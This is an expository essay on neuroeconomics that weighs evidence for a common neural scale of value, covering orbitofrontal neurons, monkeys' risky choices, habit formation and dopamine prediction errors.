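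No fixed utility function that the search could find did as well, which counts against a single stored scale even as an as-if model. But Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, found signs that the online subjects had often chosen carelessly. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, their choices were too close to an even split. A model trained on laboratory choices, with noise added, predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them directly. Some of the patterns in Peterson's results may therefore reflect inattention.

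*A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, goes beyond gambles. It describes Centaur, a language model they trained further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that this does not make it a model of the mind. In a test of short-term memory, they found that it could repeat as many as 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, so it lacks a limit that shapes how people think.

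A model that predicts very well is useful to psychologists because it shows how much regularity there is in people's choices, and so how much a simpler theory has missed. But very different processes can lead to the same choices. Walasek and Brown describe a rule that decides by whichever attribute varies most between the options, and that matches the predictions of many utility models without computing a utility. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, prospect theory, decision by sampling and the priority heuristic all predict the usual pair of answers, so collecting those answers from more people would not distinguish between the three theories. An experimenter would learn more by showing people a list of prices beforehand, or by recording which number they look at first.

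## Is there a common scale of value in the brain?

Many neuroscientists think that the brain chooses between an apple and an orange in three steps.

1. It assigns the apple a number, which reflects taste, hunger, price and everything else that matters to the chooser.
2. It assigns the orange a number on the same scale.
3. It compares the two numbers, and the chooser takes the fruit with the larger one.

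The numbers are called subjective values, and the scale is called a common currency because it has to cover water, money, effort and delay as well as fruit. Economists usually don't claim that the brain contains such numbers. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but may never have studied it. If neuroscientists could find the numbers in the brain and show that changing one changes the choice, they would turn the as-if model into a process model.

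### Neurons that track the value of juice

Researchers have looked for a common scale mainly in two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain: the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, next to it towards the midline. The evidence from people comes mostly from brain scans and from patients. A review, *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021), reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects how much people will pay for foods in an auction. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) cites studies that link degeneration or dysfunction of the human orbitofrontal cortex to abnormal decisions. A scan averages over many neurons, so researchers studying single neurons mostly record from monkeys.

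In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys encode economic value. The monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts, and the researchers inferred from the choices how much each juice was worth to them. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe three groups of neurons that this line of work has identified:

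- Offer value cells encode the value of one of the offers.
- Chosen value cells encode the value of whichever offer the monkey takes.
- Chosen juice cells encode which juice the monkey takes.

Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. A chosen value cell should fire equally whether the monkey chooses the one drop of grape or the three drops of apple, even though they differ in taste and amount. An offer value cell for grape should fire more when two drops of grape are offered than when one is, whichever juice the monkey chooses. Together, the three groups encode the values needed for a comparison and its result, which is why Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues think the comparison happens in this region.

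*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that an offer value cell's firing rate rises linearly with value, but less steeply when the range of values is wider. Suppose a cell always uses its full range of 0 to 20 spikes a second. An offer worth 2 units produces 20 spikes a second when it is the best available, but only 10 when the best is worth 4. If the rest of the brain compared raw firing rates, widening the range of grape juice on offer would make any given amount of it seem worth less. Yet changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so the study concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. Firing rates are therefore on a common scale only after this correction.

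### Changing choices with electric current

A neuron could track value without influencing the choice. To test for influence, Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as the animals made choices. They report in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) that a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices predictably, while a high current made choices more erratic.

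Because the cells adapt to the range of values in a session, one can predict a bias. Suppose the values of grape juice run from 0 to 2 units and those of apple juice from 0 to 4, and the cells for each juice use their full range of 20 spikes a second to cover those values. If the current adds 2 spikes a second to both kinds of cell, it adds 0.2 units to the apparent value of grape and 0.4 to that of apple. The monkey should therefore choose apple more often than usual. The researchers found biases that depended on the range of values, and they attribute them to extra activity in offer value cells.

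The high current was harder to interpret, because it could have spread to nearby nerve fibres and disturbed other regions. In the 2022 experiment, Ballesta and colleagues therefore used only 5 to 15 microamps, compared with up to 125 before. Two monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other, then chose by looking at a target. Each session had about 400 trials, and the current was on in half of those that offered a real choice. It came on during the first offer in some sessions and during the second in others.

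For each session, the researchers fitted a curve relating the chance of choosing the less preferred juice to its amount relative to the other. The point where the curve crosses 50% gives the relative value of the juices, and the curve's steepness shows how consistently the monkey chose. In 42 sessions, the researchers applied the current during the second offer, and the curve became less steep, but the relative value did not change substantially. In 49 sessions, they applied it during the first offer, and the steepness did not change significantly. A monkey has to value both offers but can compare them only after seeing the second, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the weak current disrupted the comparison and left the values intact.

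They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The monkeys made no more errors and responded no faster or slower with the current on, so they had not lost interest. The monkeys also didn't fall back on repeating their last choice or always looking to one side. The current probably didn't disrupt the planning of eye movements either, because the region does not seem to represent directions in space, as the title of *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2014) indicates.

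These experiments are good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex influences monkeys' choices between juices, but weaker evidence for a common currency. If the neurons encoded only how strongly the monkey preferred grape to apple, disturbing them would also make its choices erratic. The biases produced by low current are more informative, because the researchers predicted them from how offer value cells adapt. In an article from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa said that the same circuit probably helps people decide which career to choose and whom to marry. That can't be inferred from monkeys choosing juice, because careers and drinks differ in much more than their value.

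### Testing the preference axioms on monkeys

There would be little point in looking for a numerical scale of value in monkeys' brains if their choices didn't fit one, so Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Cambridge has tested whether monkeys satisfy the preference axioms. Monkeys make good subjects because they will make hundreds of choices a day for real drinks, while people often answer only a few questions about imaginary money.

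*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) tested continuity with four monkeys. In the simplest version, a monkey chose between a guaranteed medium amount of juice and a gamble between a larger and a smaller amount. As the chance of the larger amount rose, all four monkeys went from mostly refusing the gamble to mostly taking it, with a point of indifference in between. A monkey that always chose the largest prize, however unlikely, would have had no such point. The result suggests that monkeys trade probability against amount, which they would need to do to put both on one scale. The experiment could not have detected a violation that depends on infinitely small probabilities, but a monkey could not notice those either.

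In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) tested the independence axiom with three monkeys. Each monkey faced 18 versions of Allais's problem and 18 common-ratio problems, with prizes of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 millilitres of liquid. The monkeys' usual choice reversed significantly in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%). One monkey accounted for eight of these reversals, all in the opposite direction to the one Allais expected. Smaller but significant shifts in the proportion of choices occurred in 50 tests (46%), although noise alone can cause such shifts in common-ratio problems. In Allais's problem, where the researchers count these shifts as violations, they occurred in 22 of 54 tests (41%).

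These monkeys had learned the task over more than 10,000 trials and received a real reward each time, so neither imaginary stakes nor unfamiliar questions can explain the violations. The researchers suggest that practice may have made outright reversals rare. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that people and monkeys made comparable risky choices. This is some reason to think the recordings from monkeys are relevant to people, at least for simple gambles.

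Failures of independence are evidence against expected utility but not against a common scale, because prospect theory, which fitted the monkeys' choices better, also gives each gamble a single number. Choices that satisfy continuity support only the claim that the monkeys choose as if they assigned each gamble a value on such a scale.

### What else the neurons could be encoding

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue most thoroughly against the common currency, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They accept that the brain can work out values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. By "value" they mean a number that belongs to an option in itself and can be compared with the number for any other good, so a ranking of the available options would not count.

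Their main objection is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. A monkey offered more juice pays more attention to the offer, becomes more aroused and moves more vigorously. A neuron that encoded any of these, or the planned movement, would look like a value neuron. Ballesta's experiments are fairly safe from the criticism about planned movement, because both offers appeared in the centre of the screen and the positions of the targets varied from trial to trial. Attention is much harder to exclude, because a monkey can attend to something without looking at it.

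Neurons might also encode which option is present instead of how good it is. Suppose a neuron responds differently to each of three pictures, for reasons unrelated to value. Its three responses can fall in six possible orders. One matches the order of the pictures' values and another reverses it, so the neuron's firing has a one-in-three chance of seeming to rise or fall steadily with value. With four pictures the chance drops to one in twelve. Hayden and Niv point out that most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and that some fire less as value rises, as one would expect if many of the correlations were accidental.

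This explanation doesn't easily account for how the neurons respond when an animal's needs change. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), neurons in this region respond less to an odour that signals a juice after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour hasn't changed, so the neurons can't be encoding only its identity. They could still be encoding attention, since an animal that has had enough juice has less reason to attend to the odour.

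Hayden and Niv also argue that the responses depend too much on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment on monkeys by Léon Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks like a preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) similarly reports many neurons that encode the difference in value between two options once the second appears. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did find responses that stayed the same whatever the alternative, and adaptation to the range of values could explain some of the responses that changed. Hayden and Niv acknowledge both points but think that most of the findings favour a relative code.

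Single neurons often respond to several things at once, so few of them encode value alone, but many neurons could still encode a common scale of value together. Suppose one neuron's firing rate equals value plus a signal for the choice, and another's equals value minus the same signal. Adding the two rates gives twice the value, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the choice signal. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys weighing benefits against drawbacks. They found that individual neurons had complex responses, but the population represented value and choice in separable ways.

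### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

An animal could also learn to choose well without storing a value for each option. Hayden and Niv describe a standard method from computer science with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation. The actor stores a tendency to take each action and strengthens that tendency whenever the result is better than the critic estimated.

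Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that presses them equally often gets 2.25 drops on average, and the critic's estimate settles there. The third lever gives more than this estimate, so the actor's tendency to press it rises, while the first lever gives less, so the tendency to press it falls. As the animal improves, the critic's estimate rises, and the lever that gives 2 drops falls further below it. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then makes the best choice every time, but these tendencies don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

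Some experiments on people fit this account. Li and Daw (2011) showed people the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Their choices and brain signals suggested that they were adjusting a preference between the two options rather than tracking the value of each separately. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When people later had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won. A learned tendency to choose that option would explain the mistake, since it had been the right choice in its own pair. But a brain that stored values relative to the average of each pair would make the same mistake. The result is therefore evidence against a single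 scale for all four options, but it doesn't show that people store no values at all.

The actor-critic method still needs a common currency, because the critic has to add up different kinds of reward and subtract costs to calculate whether a result was better than expected. Hayden and Niv grant that such learning models presuppose a common scale, but add that it need not be consistent in the way economists require. The method needs this scale for learning, but not for choosing. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) reports this division in rats. If it also holds in people, their brains could contain value signals that shape later choices without people consulting them when they choose.

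### Silencing the region in rats and mice

If choices depend on value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing that region should disrupt choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as bacon, banana and chocolate. The rats chose by touching one of two screens, each with a symbol whose shape showed the flavour and whose markings showed the number of pellets. The researchers had made neurons in the middle part of the region sensitive to light, so that a laser could silence them from the start of a trial until the rat chose.

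The laser had no detectable effect on the rats' choices. On average, the rats were indifferent when the ratio between the two numbers of pellets was about 1.65 to 1, whether the laser was on or off, and their choices were no more erratic with it on. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth in that ratio. The silencing did work, since the laser changed the same rats' behavior in another task, where each reward takes more work than the last. The team had earlier silenced the outer part of the region, which also didn't affect these choices.

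Other researchers have found the opposite. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, report that rats needed activity in the lower outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in a connected region deeper in the brain to make economic decisions. Ballesta and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made mice choose more erratically. The mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same side or repeating their last choice.

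Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can each support economic choice, so that others take over when one is inactive. This would also reconcile their result with the experiments on monkeys, since a region can influence a choice while it is working even if the animal could choose without it, and a misleading signal may disrupt the choice more than no signal would. The rats had also practised for a long time with the symbols and flavours, and may have needed the region only while learning. This doesn't establish what happens in people, but it makes it unlikely that rats keep their only scale of value in the orbitofrontal cortex.

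### Can a rule without utilities make the same choices?

The rule of choosing by whichever attribute varies most, which Walasek and Brown describe, comes from *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015). For two gambles that each offer one prize or nothing, it works as follows.

1. Divide the difference between the two probabilities by their average.
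2. Divide the difference between the two prizes by their average.
3. Choose by whichever attribute gives the larger result, and ignore the other.

For example, a person might choose between a 60% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $12. The difference in probability divided by the mean probability is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40, while the same ratio for the prizes is 2 / 11, or about 0.18. The person therefore chooses by probability and takes the first gamble, which also has the higher expected value, at $6.00 against $4.80.

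The two methods always agree. Let P be the average probability and R the average prize, so that one gamble offers a probability of P + p and a prize of R + r, and the other P − p and R − r. The first has the higher expected value when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

which simplifies to

p/P > −r/R

If the first gamble has the better chance but the smaller prize, p is positive and r is negative. The inequality then holds exactly when the relative difference in probability is larger than the relative difference in prize, which is when the rule chooses by probability. The same method works after replacing the prizes with their utilities or distorting the probabilities as in prospect theory.

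Piantadosi and Hayden simulated many pairs of gambles to see how a neuron would behave if it encoded only the difference on the deciding attribute. Its activity would correlate at 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A researcher who averaged over many trials could easily mistake it for a neuron that compares values. The problem is worse for brain scans of people, because neurons that each encode a single attribute could together look like a signal for overall value.

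Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, replied that the rule cannot choose between an apple and an orange. The rule divides the difference between two quantities by their average, which works for probabilities but not for flavours, because apple flavour is not larger or smaller than orange flavour. He argues that flavours can be compared only by their subjective value, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Many of the recordings that support a common currency come from monkeys choosing between flavours, so he denies that Piantadosi and Hayden have found another explanation for them.

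He also gave an example without flavours, a choice between lottery tickets with different costs, prizes and chances of winning. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth $1 if the prize is $10, but $10 if the prize is $100. A buyer therefore has to multiply the chance by the prize to decide whether a better chance justifies a higher cost. Someone who compares each attribute separately will sometimes choose the wrong ticket.

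Piantadosi and Hayden had suggested giving each flavour a number, which does make the rule work. Suppose a drop of grape is worth 3, a drop of apple is worth 1, and the monkey must choose between one drop of grape and four drops of apple. The flavours differ by 2 / 2 = 1.0 and the amounts by 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the monkey goes by amount and takes the apple, which is worth 4 against 3 for the grape. The rule avoids computing a total for each offer, but it still requires assigning values to goods, because it now depends on grape being worth three times as much as apple.

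A similar problem arises with more than two attributes. Piantadosi and Hayden's general method compares the options on each attribute, adds up the differences and picks the option that comes out ahead. Someone choosing between two apartments might find that one is $200 a month cheaper and the other is ten minutes closer to work. To add these differences, the person has to convert dollars and minutes into the same units. The method therefore still uses a common scale, but for differences instead of whole options. Padoa-Schioppa has the stronger argument about flavours, while Piantadosi and Hayden have shown that a correlation with value does not establish that the brain computes a total value for each option.

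A monkey could also choose between juices without giving flavours a value, by learning a rule for each pair, such as "take grape unless there is more than three times as much apple". These rules need not agree. If one drop of grape is as good as three of apple, and one of apple is as good as two of water, a common scale implies that one of grape is as good as six of water, but a separate rule for grape and water could set any other rate. Gardner and colleagues found that their rats' preferences were transitive across pairs that shared a flavour. This is expected if the rats used a common scale, but separate rules could also happen to agree.

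### A simulated circuit

Researchers can also test the hypothesis by seeing whether a brain-like network comes to encode values when it learns to choose. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang trained simulated networks of 256 neurons, 80% of which excited other neurons while the rest inhibited them. The networks learned five tasks by trial and error, including choices between two goods, three goods, gambles, and bundles of goods.

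All 20 networks developed cells resembling the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells of monkeys. The connections that brought in information about the offers also stored how much each good was worth. In a further 50 networks, the strength of these connections accounted for 84% of the variation in the value inferred from the networks' choices. The neurons then compared the offers by competition. Neurons favouring one option activated inhibitory neurons, which suppressed the neurons favouring the other. When Battista and colleagues removed the connections among the neurons, the networks could no longer choose but still carried information about the values.

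The networks could also value unfamiliar offers. Ten of them learned only from gambles in which the amount and the probability never varied together, yet they still chose well when both varied, which they could not have done by memorising a response to each offer. The model also helps to explain mixed coding, since most of its task-related neurons responded to several things at once, while a smaller group responded to only one.

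The simulation shows that a circuit with some of the brain's constraints could carry out the three steps. It can't show that the brain does, because the researchers built a common scale into the training. They rewarded the networks with a single number calculated from the value, amount and probability of the good. They also trained one of the outputs to predict future reward, which encouraged the networks to represent value. A monkey is rewarded with juice, so its brain would have to produce any common scale itself. Battista and colleagues compare their networks with earlier recordings from monkeys, and they do not claim that the orbitofrontal cortex is the only region that computes values. One of their predictions could be tested directly by silencing the neurons that fire less as value rises. Doing this impaired the networks' choices, so it should impair an animal's choices too.

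### The experiment that would separate the two views

Values on a common scale should add up, and Hayden and Niv propose using this to test the common currency hypothesis. Suppose a monkey learns that each of two pictures signals 0.1 millilitres of juice and that a third signals 0.2. The researchers then show it the first two pictures together for the first time, as a single offer. If the neurons encode value, the pair should produce nearly the same pattern of activity as the third picture. If they encode the identity of the pictures, there is no reason to expect this match. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this experiment.

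Attention could produce the same result, since a monkey may attend equally to any offer of 0.2 millilitres. Hayden and Niv add a second test, which changes a preference without changing the reward. Researchers can make people choose something more often by directing their attention to it or showing it to them repeatedly. This training should change the responses of neurons that encode preference, but not of neurons that encode the value of the reward. They report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change. A defender of the common currency could answer that the training made the option more valuable to the chooser. If value always changes with preference, no experiment can tell the two kinds of neuron apart, and if it does not, researchers need a way to measure value that doesn't rely on choices. Hayden and Niv see no way around this difficulty, so the test of addition is more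 promising.

A test of the common-currency view would have to include different goods, because a test with juice alone couldn't distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode only the amount of liquid. A monkey might learn to value a drop of grape juice, a piece of food and a larger drink of water, in amounts that made it indifferent between the water and the other two together. On the common-currency view, the juice and food together should then produce the same pattern of neural activity as the water, even the first time the monkey saw them as one offer. Researchers could then silence the neurons at different moments. If silencing them during the offer impaired the monkey's next choice, the monkey was using the values to choose. If silencing them while it drank impaired only later choices, it was using the values to learn.

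## How learning turns means into ends

A value signal that the brain uses only for learning can still change what a person wants later. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for the things it buys, but some come to want it for itself and would rather have it than spend it. On the axioms-plus-consequences picture, a theorem has turned into an axiom. This can't happen in Yudkowsky's decision system, where new information changes beliefs about what leads to what but doesn't change the utility function.

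A means can become an end when a brain stores only how good the means has been, because the brain may then go on valuing it after the original end has gone. A brain that stores what a person wants, and separately stores what leads to what, can work out the value of the means afresh each time.

### How value passes back from a reward

Temporal-difference learning is a method from computer science that many neuroscientists use as a model of the brain. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow from each situation. On moving from one situation to the next, it calculates a prediction error:

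δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turn out better than the learner estimated and negative if they turn out worse. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a light always comes before a tone, and the tone before a drop of juice worth 1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

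| After trial | V(light) | V(tone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first trial, only the tone gains value, because it comes just before the juice. On the second trial, the light gains value from the tone, even though juice never comes straight after the light. Both estimates approach 1 with practice. In the same way, a shopper's car keys could gain value from the car, the car from the supermarket, and the supermarket from the chocolate. You can't tell from the final numbers which of these the shopper wanted in the first place.

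Each number is a cached value, a stored estimate of how good something is without the reasons for it. Caching saves work because the learner doesn't have to trace the whole chain before every choice, but a cached value can become outdated when something at the end of the chain changes.

### When the food becomes worthless

Researchers can test animals by removing the supposed end. Suppose a rat has learned that a lever produces food, and the lever has a cached value of 1. The food then becomes worthless. A rat that plans can combine "the lever gives food" with "the food is worth 0", so the lever is worth 0 to it at once. If the rat has only the cached value, its estimate falls only when it presses the lever and gets nothing of value, so a year without access to the lever would leave the value at 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each press removes a tenth of the remaining value, which is still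 about 0.48 after seven presses and takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1.

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard version of this test in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the rats want the pellets less, either by letting them eat their fill or by making them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so they can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

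After moderate training, rats press a lever less for spoiled food than for food they still want. They must therefore remember what the lever produces and take account of how much they want it now. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. After extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite studies of brain damage in rodents as evidence that the two kinds of behaviour depend on different brain systems. However, rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after a great deal of practice.

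The test could settle some of the cases that Goetz thinks have no right answer, such as the professor who came to lecture from the left of the room. If he knew that a new class would pay equal attention wherever he stood, and he still walked to the left, his choice of position would no longer depend on getting attention.

Pressing a lever out of habit is not quite the same as wanting to press it. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) describes experiments by González and colleagues that are a closer parallel to Mill's case. Rats learned to associate a neutral flavour with sugar. After short training, rats that had just had plenty of sugar no longer preferred the flavour, but after longer training they still preferred it, even when full of the sugar that first made it attractive.

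### Trying to create habits in people

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same change in people. In their first experiment, Cambridge students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the left or right wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that wrist was safe. On average, the students responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist and 2% less to the signal for the other. Students with much more practice adjusted about as well as the rest.

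| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

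None of the five experiments showed that extra training makes people keep responding for things they no longer want. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials adjusted slightly worse than people with 4, but people with 96 trials did not. The results of the last three experiments were each about four times as likely if extra training makes no difference. The two experiments with snacks repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, then the only one to have produced habits in people by overtraining. Two other teams have since failed to reproduce its result.

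The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took more than 250. Or people may form habits in the laboratory but override them. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave the old, habitual response when they had to answer very quickly, and the right one when they had more time.

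In the two studies that failed to repeat Tricomi's result, most subjects went on pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after a single day of training. The two teams inferred that they had failed because the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubted that these people had stopped wanting the snack. They did not have to eat it straight away, so some may have been earning it for later.

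They therefore used money in place of food, and after training they made one of the two outcomes cost money. Most of the 107 students analysed stopped pressing for that outcome, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the earlier data, they found more habit-like pressing among people who still found the food pleasant. That remaining liking for the food is the better explanation, because the test works only if people no longer want the supposed end.

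Changing the test has had mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a method in which pressing prevents the reward instead of producing it, and did not find habits either. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which trained people through a game on their phones, found that longer training made them less sensitive to the reward losing value. The most engaged players practised more than the others but were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone doesn't determine whether a habit forms.

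De Wit and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They had not come to value stale popcorn, or they would have eaten it in both places.

Cached values may not produce human habits. In two studies that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who relied more on planning in a separate task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. Their reliance on cached values did not predict how well they adjusted.

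### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in thirsty monkeys that heard a tone before receiving juice. At first, the neurons fired at the juice but not at the tone. Once a monkey had learned what the tone meant, they fired at the tone and no longer at the juice. If the tone sounded and no juice came, their activity dropped when the juice was due. Caplin and Dean, in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008), describe how these recordings disproved neuroscientists' earlier view that dopamine converted experiences into a common scale of reward.

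The temporal-difference rule predicts all of this. Before learning, the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After learning, an unexpected tone raises the expected reward from about 0 to 1, so the error comes at the tone. The juice then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) connects these signals to choices between gambles. One gamble gave an animal 0.5 or 0.8 millilitres of juice with equal chances, and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2. Both average 0.65 millilitres, but the animal's choices implied that the second had higher expected utility. The researchers recorded its dopamine responses to the four amounts and used them as rewards for a simulated temporal-difference learner. The learner also came to value the second gamble more. An animal could therefore learn from its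 dopamine responses how much it wants each amount, and not just how large the amount is.

Dopamine also affects behaviour. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) cites experiments in which animals repeated an action after researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons, and others in which inhibiting these neurons stopped natural rewards from reinforcing actions. It points out that most experiments that artificially activated dopamine neurons measured behaviour and not neural activity, which leaves open whether dopamine creates values elsewhere in the brain or strengthens actions in some other way.

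Another difficulty is that many signals resemble a prediction error. A neuron that responds to surprise, for example, will also fire more for unexpected juice. Researchers can't tell these signals apart by measuring rewards and expectations, because neither is observable. Caplin and Dean therefore worked out conditions that a signal satisfies if and only if some assignment of rewards and expectations makes it a prediction error. They took the idea from how economists test for a utility function. For gambles in which a person wins or loses $5, the conditions are as follows.

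1. If winning produces more activity than losing in one gamble, it does so in every gamble that can end either way.
2. If winning produces more activity in one gamble than in another, so does losing.
3. A result that was certain beforehand produces the same activity whether it is a win or a loss.

A person with a 25% chance of winning expects −$2.50 on average, so a win produces an error of 7.5 and a loss an error of −2.5. With a 75% chance, the errors are 2.5 and −7.5. These numbers satisfy the first two conditions, and a certain result produces no error. A pure surprise signal would reflect only the size of the error, not its sign. It would be stronger for a win in the first gamble but stronger for a loss in the second, which would break the first condition.

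Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, applied these conditions to scans of people's brains. The conditions held for activity in the striatum (a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine), the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula violated them, which they note rules out every version of the prediction-error model for that region. It may instead signal how much an outcome stands out. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports that a magnetic signal 320 milliseconds after a win or loss also satisfied the conditions reasonably well.

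These results are better evidence than a correlation with one learning model, because they test all prediction-error models at once. But the third condition requires finding no difference, which is more likely when measurements are noisy. Brain scans also track blood flow, not dopamine. The human brain seems to contain signals of the right form, but the scans can't show that these signals teach people what to want.

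Other experiments suggest that dopamine has a wider role. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that learned to predict one neutral cue from another before any reward was involved. Dopamine release reflected errors in these predictions too. In a later test, it also reflected value that the rats could only have inferred by combining what they had learned about the cues and about the reward. An earlier review, *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017), describes evidence that prediction errors contribute to much more than passing value from a reward to a cue. If dopamine helps animals learn what leads to what, it supports planning as well as caching.

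### A teaching signal without value

Some dopamine signals may carry no information about value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to go to a port on one side when they heard mostly high tones and to a port on the other side when they heard mostly low ones, rewarding correct choices with water. Dopamine at the rear of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards one side but hardly responded to the water.

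The researchers propose that this signal represents an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. Suppose the link between high tones and going left has a strength of 0.5, and each left turn after a high tone closes a tenth of the gap between that strength and 1. The strength rises to 0.55 after one turn and to about 0.83 after ten. The calculation doesn't include the water. If the mouse stopped wanting water but still turned left after high tones, the link would grow stronger, whereas a cached value would fall.

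Several results support this interpretation. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar sound. Rewards larger or smaller than usual didn't change it. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there at the moment of choice, mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Stimulation at the time of the reward didn't affect their choices. The mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so it was probably neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

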